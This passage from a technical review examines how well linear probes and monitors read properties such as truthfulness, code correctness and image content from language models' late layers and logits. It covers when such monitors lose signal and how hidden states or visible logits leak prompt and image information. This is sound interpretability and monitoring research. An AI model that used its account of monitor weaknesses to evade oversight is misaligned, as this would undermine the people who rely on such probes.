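They also compared three methods of picking out the false claims among those that both probes had accepted: a detector trained on the same dataset, a detector trained on other datasets, and a score based on the probes' confidence. Testing each method with two types of probe at two earlier depths gave twelve comparisons with the final layer. Only one difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Reading mass-mean probes at half depth improved the AUROC of the detector trained on the same dataset by 0.024 (0.002 to 0.049), but one such result in twelve could easily be chance.

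The intervals come from resampling the models, because pairs that share a model aren't independent. With only nine models, some intervals are wide enough to include a loss of several points. The design avoids the bias of searching for the best layer, but testing at three depths could miss a narrow peak.

The test does not directly measure how accurately the probes classify claims as true or false at each depth. False agreement can stay the same even when the probes make fewer errors, if those errors become more correlated. The set of claims the detectors rank also changes with depth, because it includes only the claims that both probes accepted at that depth.

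Pooling mattered more than depth. A token can't attend to later ones, so the "Yes" and "No" versions of a claim have identical states until the last token. Averaging over all $L$ tokens and subtracting one version from the other gives

$$\bar h_{\text{Yes}} - \bar h_{\text{No}} = \frac{h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}}{L},$$

which is the last-token difference divided by the length of the text. Long claims therefore produce weaker signals than short ones. When Gorbett and colleagues read the last token instead of the average, false agreement fell by 1.9 points for mass-mean probes, to 9.1%, and by 3.4 points for logistic probes, to 8.8%.

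| Study | Vector read | Penalty on weights | Final state normalised? | Last layer or layers compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | One per text, pooling unspecified | MTEB's standard classifier | Unspecified | 2 to 16 points lower, mostly on tasks without a probe |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | One per text, pooling unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified for the probes | Late layers 10% to 20% below the peak |
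| Tikhomirova and Wulff | The word's own tokens, averaged | Ridge, 1,000 to 10,000 | Yes, like every other layer | $R^2$ 0.051 lower in the last fifth of decoders |
| Hai and Li | All tokens, averaged | Squared weights, $C=1$ | Unspecified | Almost equal on the easy test, 0.9 to 6.0 points lower on the hard one |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Last token, "Yes" or "No" | None for mass-mean, unspecified for logistic | Unspecified | No clear difference |

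If a paper doesn't specify the normalisation, its last layer may differ from the others in more than depth. Hai and Li standardise each coordinate, which cancels the learned multipliers of the final normalisation but not its rescaling of each token vector's length.

### Which properties suffer most

The identity of the current token is one property that clearly becomes harder to read near the output. Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify a token from its state. Each probe mapped the state linearly and compared the result with the model's input embeddings. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Performance partly recovered in later layers but fell again near the final ones.

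A model can lose this information at the end without harming its prediction. After "Paris is the capital of", the final state has to favour "France" but no longer has to record that the last token was "of". Demographic terms are also words the model has already read, and Hai and Li's probes often detect them best in the first two layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that word frequency peaks earlier than concreteness or pleasantness, although an early peak doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss at the end.

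Properties that the next token depends on should remain easier to read linearly in late layers. If a model is about to answer yes or no, the dot product of its normalised final state with the difference between the two words' unembedding rows gives its preference exactly, however much the state shrinks in other directions.

The final layer also retains more information than the model's answer. Gorbett and colleagues compared their final-layer probes with the models' yes-or-no probabilities on the claims each model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the probes separated true claims from false ones better than the yes-or-no probabilities did, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.18 for mass-mean probes and 0.30 for logistic probes. The advantage was smaller on film reviews, reading comprehension and textual inference, where the models' confident answers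 were more often right.

These studies suggest that probes for words already read behave differently from probes for answers still to come, but the studies use different models, pooling methods and probes. A cleaner test would probe for the same property throughout and change only whether the next token depends on it. For instance, researchers could probe for sentiment at the end of a film review and again after adding "Overall, the film was".

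## Does compression cause the loss? A worked example and a test on diffusion language models

A late layer could lower a probe's score by shrinking activations along the direction that carries a property until the probe makes little use of that direction. Miglani and colleagues tested this compression explanation on models that write code. To judge their test, we need to know how this shrinking affects a linear probe.

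### Why an ideal probe loses nothing

Suppose a layer multiplies every state $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$, which may stretch some directions and shrink others by any factor except zero. A probe with direction $w$ on the old states has an exact counterpart on the new ones:

$$w' = A^{-\top}w, \qquad w'\cdot(Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}Ah = w\cdot h.$$

Every score stays the same, and so does the AUROC. An ideal linear probe (the best possible with unlimited data and no weight penalty) therefore loses nothing, even if the participation ratio falls from several hundred to nearly 1.

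Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models produce the same logits for every input, an invertible linear map relates the states that their unembeddings read. This holds when those states span the whole space and the unembeddings have full rank. For example, doubling one multiplier in the final normalisation and halving the matching column of the unembedding leaves the predictions unchanged, but the normalised state then varies twice as much along that coordinate, so its spectrum depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

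Even in an untrained network, a linear probe can recover information that explains little of the output's variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two random numbers through such a network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, although they explained only about a fifth of the variance in its output.

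### A direction shrunk a hundredfold

Real probes have limited data and usually a penalty on large weights. Take states with two coordinates. The first is the concept, which equals the label $y$: $+1$ for harmful texts and $-1$ for harmless ones. The second is $+1$ for long texts and $-1$ for short ones, and it happens to match the label in 80% of the training examples. A ridge probe minimises

$$\text{average of }(y - w\cdot x)^2 + \tau\|w\|^2.$$

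With $\tau = 0.01$, the probe relies almost entirely on the concept. If we divide the concept coordinate by 100, it needs a weight 100 times larger to contribute as much to the score as before. The penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger, so relying on text length incurs a smaller penalty.

| Concept coordinate | Penalty $\tau$ | Weight on concept | Weight on length | Concept's part of the score | Length's part |
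|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.009 | ±0.985 | ±0.009 |
| ±0.01 | 0.01 | 0.639 | 0.590 | ±0.006 | ±0.590 |
| ±0.01 | 0.000001 | 98.5 | 0.009 | ±0.985 | ±0.009 |

The middle probe classifies texts by length. On new texts whose length is unrelated to harm, its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.75, while the other two probes make no mistakes. The information is intact, since dividing the penalty by 10,000 restores the original scores.

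Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general rule. If $v_j$ is the contribution of principal direction $j$ to the score, in standard deviations, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that direction, the penalty equals

$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The effect can be large in practice. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), an excessive penalty reduced one layer's probe accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418.

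Removing the penalty may not help. With fewer examples than coordinates, a probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly. Holstege and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent then converges to the same direction as training with a vanishingly small penalty, and this direction still favours high-variance directions. A difference-of-means probe also has no penalty, but compression affects it more. Its weight on the concept is the difference between the class averages. This weight and the states both shrink a hundredfold, so the concept's part of the score shrinks 10,000-fold.

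### When standardising fails

Standardising each coordinate fixes the problem in the example above because the concept has its own coordinate, but in a real model a concept usually spreads over many coordinates.

If we rotate the two-coordinate states by 45 degrees and, for simplicity, make text length independent of the label, the variance is 1 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and 0.0001 along $(1,-1)$, which carries the concept. Both coordinates have the same variance, about 0.5, so standardising multiplies them by the same number and leaves the concept's direction with a ten-thousandth of the diagonal's variance. Whitening rotates the states to their principal directions and divides the coordinate along each one by its standard deviation, which makes the two variances equal.

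Holstege and colleagues compared whitening, standardising and no preprocessing on final-layer states. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, they measured accuracy on the group where the probe did worst. Whitening beat no preprocessing by 13.5 percentage points and standardising by 23.6, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, whitening made no significant difference.

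Whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise when there are too few examples to estimate the small variances. For states with 4,096 coordinates, a few hundred sentences are far too few without some correction. Holstege and colleagues use an estimator that adjusts the unreliable eigenvalues.

### Four other ways to fail

Compression has a recognisable sign: the linear probe recovers after whitening or with a weaker penalty. Four other causes need different experiments.

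| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer has erased the signal | Train increasingly powerful classifiers on more and more data | All stay near chance |
| Noise or rounding error hides it | Rerun the model at higher numerical precision, or average over paraphrases | The score rises |
| It survives only in a non-linear form | Train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same states | Only the non-linear probe succeeds |
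| The training sample is too small | Add training examples | The score keeps rising |

A model is unlikely to completely erase properties of the text itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in decoder-only transformers with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state, and in GPT-2 Small the smallest distances between states grew with depth. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can break the guarantee. Distinct states also don't guarantee that a probe can read a property, because the signal must be large and simple enough to use. For example, a state that identifies a program's text also determines whether the program works, but a classifier might have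 to run the program to find out.

Noise does more damage if it is added after the shrinking. Suppose two groups' centres lie 4 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Shrinking everything a hundredfold leaves that value unchanged. If a later layer then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC falls to 0.71. The same noise would have barely changed the AUROC if it had been added before the shrinking.

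Rounding is one source of late noise. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. In the rotated example, a harmful long text has coordinates of roughly 0.714 and 0.700, which remain distinct after rounding. If the concept had shrunk a thousandfold, the coordinates would be 0.7078 and 0.7064, and both would round to 0.707, so no probe could recover the concept.

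*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much rounding affects real probes. It trained 768 linear and non-linear probes for sentiment and spam on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, at four depths including the final layer. It then tested them with other batch sizes and number formats, which change how the hardware rounds.

Changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved a state by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Deeper layers were only about 1.6 times as noisy as the third layer. For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and 0.076% of the final-layer probes' individual predictions changed. Participation ratios hardly changed either.

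Verdicts changed more often while the models were generating text, with 2.8% changing at the twentieth token. Most of these changes occurred because rounding had sometimes changed which of two nearly equally likely next tokens was chosen, so the two runs produced different text from then on. When both runs had generated the same tokens, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed. AUROC changed by no more than 0.05 points in any of these tests.

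Rounding error therefore seems too small to explain a late loss of several points on tasks like these. But sentiment and spam are easy tasks, and a monitor that must keep false alarms rare could be more sensitive to rounding, as Khatri notes. The rounding noise tended to be largest along the directions where the states vary most, which should protect weak directions, but Khatri checked only the top 50 directions.

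### Information that no straight direction captures

The simplest non-linear case is a property that depends on whether two features agree. Lee and Kondor embedded two random signs in 64 dimensions and used probes to predict whether the signs were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1%, about chance, and a quadratic probe scored 100%.

A shortage of dimensions can produce the same problem. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), two features share one dimension. Each is present with probability $p$, and the first pushes the state up while the second pushes it down. The best linear readout explains half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout that ignores negative values explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the first feature's variance, or 99% if $p$ is 0.01. In simulations with 10,000 features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes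 failed, but a method that searched for a few active features recovered nearly all of them.

How many dimensions linear readouts need depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if $m$ features have random directions and $k$ of them are active, a simple linear readout keeps interference within its allowance with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

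$$d \ge \frac{2k}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\alpha$ is the share of it reserved for noise. With 10,000 features, an acceptable error of 0.5 and a 1% risk of failure, each active feature needs about 116 dimensions if there is no noise, so 4,096 dimensions are enough for 35 active features. Reserving half the error for noise reduces this number to eight. A late layer could exceed such a limit by removing directions altogether, but not by only shrinking them, because an ideal probe can undo the shrinking.

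Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that anything a model reads through a linear step, such as the unembedding, must be represented linearly, in the same subspace in every context. They trained a small transformer on modular division with an MLP in place of the unembedding. In one run, the MLP got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same states got about 20%. In other runs the probe also succeeded, so a non-linear output allows a non-linear representation but doesn't require one.

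In an ordinary language model, the unembedding makes the next token's logits a linear function of the final layer's activations, but a property such as a program's correctness need not be linear in them.

### How many examples a null result needs

A small sample can hide a signal even when the layer contains it in a simple form. Hai and Li use the fact that on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative test examples, the AUROC of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a variance of

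$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}.$$

With 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a score of 0.58 is consistent with chance. They also found that cross-validation widened this spread by 17% to 31% in their setup. An auditor who gets 0.58 from a hundred sentences should report that the test was too weak to show whether the layer has the property.

Hai and Li also tested non-linear probes on simulated states that lay on a sphere, where a linear probe misses some of the separation between groups. When noise pushed the states off the sphere, the non-linear probes recovered almost none of the separation that the linear probe missed. So if states are noisy, a non-linear probe that does no better than a linear one is weak evidence against curvature.

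### Correctness in models that revise their code

An ordinary autoregressive language model writes one token after another. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) describes a different kind, the masked diffusion language model. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. To write a program, the model starts with every position masked and fills in the blanks over several steps.

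Miglani and colleagues tested whether they could predict from the states of six such models if a program will pass its tests. Their probe is the difference between the mean states of passing and failing programs, after averaging the states over all of each program's tokens. They calculated AUROC separately for each programming problem and then averaged the results, so a probe couldn't score well just by recognising hard problems.

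The best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models. In LLaDA-flash, which has about 102 billion parameters, AUROC dropped towards the final layer. This suggested the compression hypothesis, that late layers hide correctness as they convert representations towards output tokens.

The most detailed tests used a different model, DiffuCoder-7B, with 95 attempts at 19 problems. The final layer scored 0.838, and the best layer scored 0.842. Applying the final normalisation to the averaged state gave 0.816. A small MLP with 64 hidden units did no better than the best linear probe, so there was no sign of a non-linear signal that the linear probe had missed.

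Another test split each state into two parts, one within the 64 strongest directions of the output embedding matrix and one containing everything else.

| DiffuCoder layer | Within the 64 output directions | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| Final layer | 0.741 | 0.811 |

If late layers had moved correctness into the main output directions, the score in those directions should have risen. It fell by 0.040, more than the 0.018 drop elsewhere. Miglani and colleagues conclude that DiffuCoder keeps a strong correctness signal at the end and provides no evidence for the compression mechanism.

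The model's uncertainty supports the first half of that conclusion. Ranking the programs by DiffuCoder's confidence, measured from its output probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.838. The model computes those probabilities from its final states, so the states must contain enough information to rank programs that well.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss. With 19 problems and five attempts at each, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08 for an uninformative probe's score. Comparing two layers on the same attempts cancels some of that error, but a difference of 0.004 still means little, especially because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they report.

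A larger problem is that DiffuCoder had almost no late loss to explain. Two other models did:

| Model | Best layer | Final layer, raw | Final layer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-flash | 0.800 | 0.684 | 0.698 |
| Stable-DiffCoder-8B | 0.730 | 0.609 | 0.633 |

Stable-DiffCoder has about 8 billion parameters, so the loss isn't limited to very large models. Normalising each token's vector before averaging recovers only 12% of the loss in LLaDA-flash and 20% in Stable-DiffCoder. Unequal vector lengths could account for the recovered part.

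The rest remains unexplained, because Miglani and colleagues report the non-linear probe and the split by output directions only for DiffuCoder. Compression could still explain the loss in the other two models. A difference-of-means probe is especially sensitive to shrinking, and a whitened probe would show whether shrinking is the cause.

The data differ as well. The scores for LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder come from 399 altered versions of reference programs, some of which still pass their tests, whereas DiffuCoder's come from its own attempts. DiffuCoder scored only 0.670 on a similar set of altered programs, and it might also show a late loss on those.

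### What the test leaves open for autoregressive models

In a diffusion model, the output at each position scores the token at that position. The final states of a finished program can therefore still represent the program, and averaging them combines evidence from every token. In an autoregressive model, each final state scores the next token. A monitor that reads only the last token's state has a single vector, which the late layers have prepared for predicting a token the model hasn't written yet. Any conversion towards the output could therefore reduce such a monitor's performance more than it reduced the probe's on DiffuCoder.

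Miglani and colleagues also probed three autoregressive models but did not repeat the final-layer tests on them. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe worked best near the end of the network, with an AUROC of 0.677, whereas DiffuCoder's best layer came earlier. If the late loss were stronger in autoregressive models, we would expect the reverse. However, the probe also averaged over the whole program here, and the models differ in their training and in the attempts tested.

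A direct test would use an autoregressive model whose last-token probes clearly get worse in the late layers, and would train each probe on more examples than the states have coordinates. Researchers could first check whether whitening the late-layer states restores the score. They could then take the stored states from a middle layer where the probe works, shrink them along the property's direction until that direction's share of the variance matches its share in the late layer, and retrain the same probe. If the score fell as far as it does in the late layer, compression would be enough to explain the loss.

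## What survives from hidden states into logits: image questions put to three models

A property that a probe can read from an autoregressive model's last hidden state may not survive the final normalisation and unembedding that produce the logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives by asking models a narrow question about a picture, then trying to recover other facts about the picture from the models' hidden states and logits.

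They tested three vision-language models, which take images and text as input: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. They used 2,400 pictures from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Each picture shows three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. For each object, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and told it to reply in one word. They also asked about absent objects, and repeated the questions on noisy and blurred copies.

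Fedzechkina and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict properties of the object in the question (the target), properties of the other objects, and the type and strength of the noise. They standardised the probes' inputs and chose the weight penalty by cross-validation, so these probes are less vulnerable to shrunken directions than probes with a fixed penalty.

### From a full hidden state to two logits

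The probes with the most information read the full hidden state at the best layer, which the researchers picked using separate validation data. Probes with less information read the logits of a fixed set of tokens, those whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. The probes with the least information read only the logits of "Yes" and "No".

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The scores are accuracies averaged over the classes, except in the last column, which gives the average error in the number of background objects. The background range covers colour, shape, material and size.

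| What the probe reads | Target colour | Target material | Target size | Background properties | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| "Yes" and "No" logits | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| All variants of yes and no (10–13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers (30–40) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50–0.57 | 1.51 |
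| Five times as many | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.99 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.84 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.60 |

Two logits reveal almost nothing about the target's colour, but 30 to 40 logits reveal nearly as much as the best hidden layer.

This also tells us something about the late layers, because a linear probe on logits is a linear probe on the final state. If $W_S$ contains the unembedding rows of the listed tokens and $\tilde h$ is the normalised final state, a probe with weights $a$ computes

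$$a\cdot(W_S\tilde h)+b=(W_S^\top a)\cdot\tilde h+b.$$

An ideal linear probe on $\tilde h$ could also use the direction $W_S^\top a$, so it does at least as well. Such a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's final state can therefore reach a colour accuracy of at least 0.84, compared with 0.85 at the best layer. By the same argument, applied to the longest list of logits, colour, material and size accuracy are each at most 0.02 lower at the final state than at the best layer in Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, and at most 0.06 lower in LLaVA-7B.

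This is consistent with a direct comparison of layers in an appendix, where Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the best hidden layer is always an intermediate one, but that the last layer is typically comparable.

Colour is an imperfect example, however, because many of the questions mention it. The researchers used the shortest description that picked out the target, and 73% of the descriptions were an adjective and a noun, such as "yellow sphere". A probe could therefore get the colour from the question alone. The same is true of shape, which every question mentions and which probes on the best hidden layer predict perfectly. Colour might also come back so quickly because the list of tokens includes colour words, whose logits could rise after a question that contains them.

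Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties a question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes predicted the mentioned properties more accurately, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones above chance from the logits for variants of "yes" and "no". They predicted the unmentioned properties with high accuracy when given about half as many logits as the model has layers.

The paper also states that the top two logits predict the type and level of noise with high accuracy, but its results don't support this. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on noise type was 0.37, against 0.33 for chance, and the squared error for noise level fell only from 1.00 to 0.78. Noise makes the models switch from "Yes" to "No", but they also answer "No" when the object is absent, so two logits can't easily distinguish these cases.

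### Background objects

Information about the background is lost sooner. With as many logits as layers, probes for the four background properties perform close to chance in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the error in the object count is two and a half times that of the best hidden layer. Even with fifteen times as many logits, probes recover some background properties only partly and others hardly at all.

Two of the four properties are hard to read from any layer, scoring only 0.65 and 0.67 even at the best layer. A crowded scene almost certainly has at least one background object that is metal and at least one that is small, so the probes have few examples where either is absent.

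The results are clearer for photographs. Using MSCOCO images of everyday scenes, the researchers asked the models about other objects and tested whether probes could detect a person. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probe accuracy was 0.94 from the best hidden layer, 0.50 (chance) from the top two logits, 0.73 from twice as many logits as layers, and 0.92 from thirteen times as many. Information about whether a person is present therefore reaches the logits, but a probe needs several hundred of them to read it well.

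It is unclear where the rest of the background information is lost. The late layers may weaken it, or it may lie in directions that the listed tokens' rows don't cover. The appendix's layer-by-layer comparison covers only noise levels and target properties, so it can't settle this. A probe for background objects on the last hidden state would distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers also applied the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned linear map and offset to each layer's state. Logits from intermediate layers almost always predicted much worse than final logits, although the hidden states at those layers predicted best. So information about the picture seems to be available in the middle layers before it reaches the directions that the unembedding uses.

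This matters for privacy because many commercial interfaces show the 20 highest logits or their probabilities. When Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced all the other logits with the lowest visible value, colour accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B was at most 0.48, well below 0.85 but four times chance. On the two properties they tested, about 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

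### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

A probe with access to all the logits would still miss some of the final state. The final normalisation removes the vector's length, which can carry information about the context. The unembedding also responds very weakly to some directions. Its singular value decomposition makes this precise:

$$W_U=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Moving the normalised state a distance $\delta$ along $v_i$ changes the logit vector by $\sigma_i\delta$ along $u_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is close to zero, even a large change along $v_i$ barely affects the logits.

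In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions therefore contribute almost nothing directly to the logits. Yet a few neurons in the last MLP, known as entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights and write almost exclusively to those directions.

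Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 10. If these neurons add a perpendicular component of length 17.3, the total length becomes 20. Normalisation then makes the useful part half as long as it would otherwise have been, which halves every logit. If two tokens compete and one leads by 4, its lead falls to 2 and its probability falls from 98% to 88%, but it remains the more likely token.

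Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the divisor was fixed. Llama 2 7B has similar neurons, and replacing their activations changed the model's confidence but rarely its predicted token.

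*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the mechanism by removing the normalisation. When a linear map replaced it in a GPT-2 Medium model, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 0.02 to 0.034.

The number of weak directions depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) count 40 in GPT-2 and 96 of 4,096 in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The share is 2.34% in four of their five models, so they seem to have used a rule of thumb rather than a natural gap in the singular values. They also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, unlike those in GPT-2, don't have especially large weights.

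Their main experiment gave models a false statement to copy, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the same sentence without its last word. Switching off the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer (context, memory or neither) in only 0.1% to 1% of cases. In four of the five models, including Llama-3-8B, the clearest shift was towards copying the context.

Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training.

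If entropy neurons add a large and variable component along a few of these weak directions, the final layer's participation ratio could fall, suggesting collapse, without any change in the ranking of tokens. A probe on the hidden state could still detect that component, but in the logits it would appear mostly as a change in overall scale. The weak directions make up only about 2% to 5% of the dimensions, so they are unlikely to explain a broad loss of information about a picture.

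Models also regulate confidence through a direction that strongly affects the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace this to a single direction in the unembedding, which they found in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with up to 405 billion parameters. If $\lambda$ is the final state's component along this direction, in suitable units, the prediction is approximately

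$$p(v)\propto p_{\text{freq}}(v)^{\lambda}\,L(v),$$

where $p_{\text{freq}}(v)$ is how often token $v$ occurs in ordinary text and $L(v)$ is the contribution of the rest of the state. With $\lambda=0$, frequency has no influence through this direction. In Llama models, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as a coherent text continues, but stays high in the 1-billion-parameter model if the tokens are shuffled. The final state thus exposes the model's reliance on word frequency along one straight direction. A probe trained for another property could pick up this signal by accident if its positive examples are more predictable than its negative ones.

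### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding also limits the probability distributions that a model can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes this limit using a matrix of logits with one row per context. If the hidden states have $d$ coordinates, this matrix has rank at most $d$. The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting the same number from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of a language have rank above $d+1$, no model of that width can match them in every context.

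In a model with one-dimensional states, three tokens might have unembedding rows $-1$, 0 and 1. For a state $h$, the logits are $-h$, 0 and $h$, so the probabilities always satisfy $p_1p_3=p_2^2$, which means the middle token can never be the single most likely one. With two dimensions and three rows spaced evenly around a circle, the model can give the tokens any probabilities above zero.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the limit seems to matter little for the tokens they are likely to choose. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with two or more dimensions can identify the most likely token and match its probability to any precision. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to many top tokens at once and shows that even a random unembedding can give them accurate probabilities.

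*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested the original hypothesis on next-token frequencies counted in training data. The best approximation of rank 2,560, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in the study, came far closer to those frequencies than even the largest trained models. The models' shortfall must therefore come mostly from something other than the rank limit. The approximation's states could take any values, whereas a model has to compute its states from the text.

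The unembedding in Llama-3-8B turns the state's 4,096 coordinates into 128,256 logits, so "bottleneck" here doesn't mean a smaller output space. The rank limit restricts which sets of logits are possible, but it doesn't remove information from the state. In the image experiments, much of the narrowing comes from giving the probe only a few of the logits.

### Why an invertible state can be hard to read

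Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states. Their proof starts with the squared distance between two such states, which is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of falling in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Gradient descent also has probability zero of moving the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

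*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the same reasoning to the output, sketching a proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token distributions. In exact arithmetic, the full list of probabilities therefore identifies the prompt, even though it doesn't preserve the length of the final state.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the stored state, then moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds on average. The researchers leave recovering the text from only the last token's state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that, in general, a unique answer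 can still be difficult to compute.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information isn't the reason. A linear probe can fail even when every prompt has its own state. Suppose a model's states had one coordinate, and alternating English and French prompts received the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each state would identify its prompt, but a linear probe can only separate values above a threshold from those below it, so its accuracy at telling English from French would be close to 50%.

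A counting theorem by Thomas Cover implies that, barring unlucky alignments, a linear probe with an offset can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 states if each state has 4,096 coordinates. For 8,194 states, it can fit exactly half of the possible labellings, and for 100,000, practically none. A property is therefore linearly readable on many texts only if training has arranged the states suitably. An invertible matrix preserves such an arrangement, but the map from prompts to states is nonlinear, so it may not preserve one even if it is invertible.

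The differences between states can also be too small to use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts' states grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.62 after the last. But the state vectors also get longer with depth, so this growth doesn't show that prompts become easier to tell apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found that the worst-case separation could shrink substantially with longer texts and coarser rounding.

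In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained an inverter that recovered 94% of prompts exactly from clean GPT-2 hidden states. It recovered none exactly after Bell added noise that was strongest in the coordinates with the least influence on the prediction.

A linear probe doesn't need an invertible state. If a layer gave one state to all pictures with a blue target and another to all pictures with a red one, a probe could tell the two colours apart perfectly, even though nobody could reconstruct the picture from the state.

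## Month arithmetic in three models: direction, length and the switch to prediction

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the model still uses it there. Researchers test for use by changing the state at that layer and seeing whether the prediction changes. Haim and McNamee (2026) ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions about months. Their paper, *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, is a retitled version of the one comparing full stops with other tokens.

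### Two ways to turn May into June

Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". Haim and McNamee took whichever of the twelve month names had the highest logit as the model's answer. Scored this way, Llama gets 95% right, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%, where guessing would give 8%. The task comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which reported that some models arrange the months in a circle.

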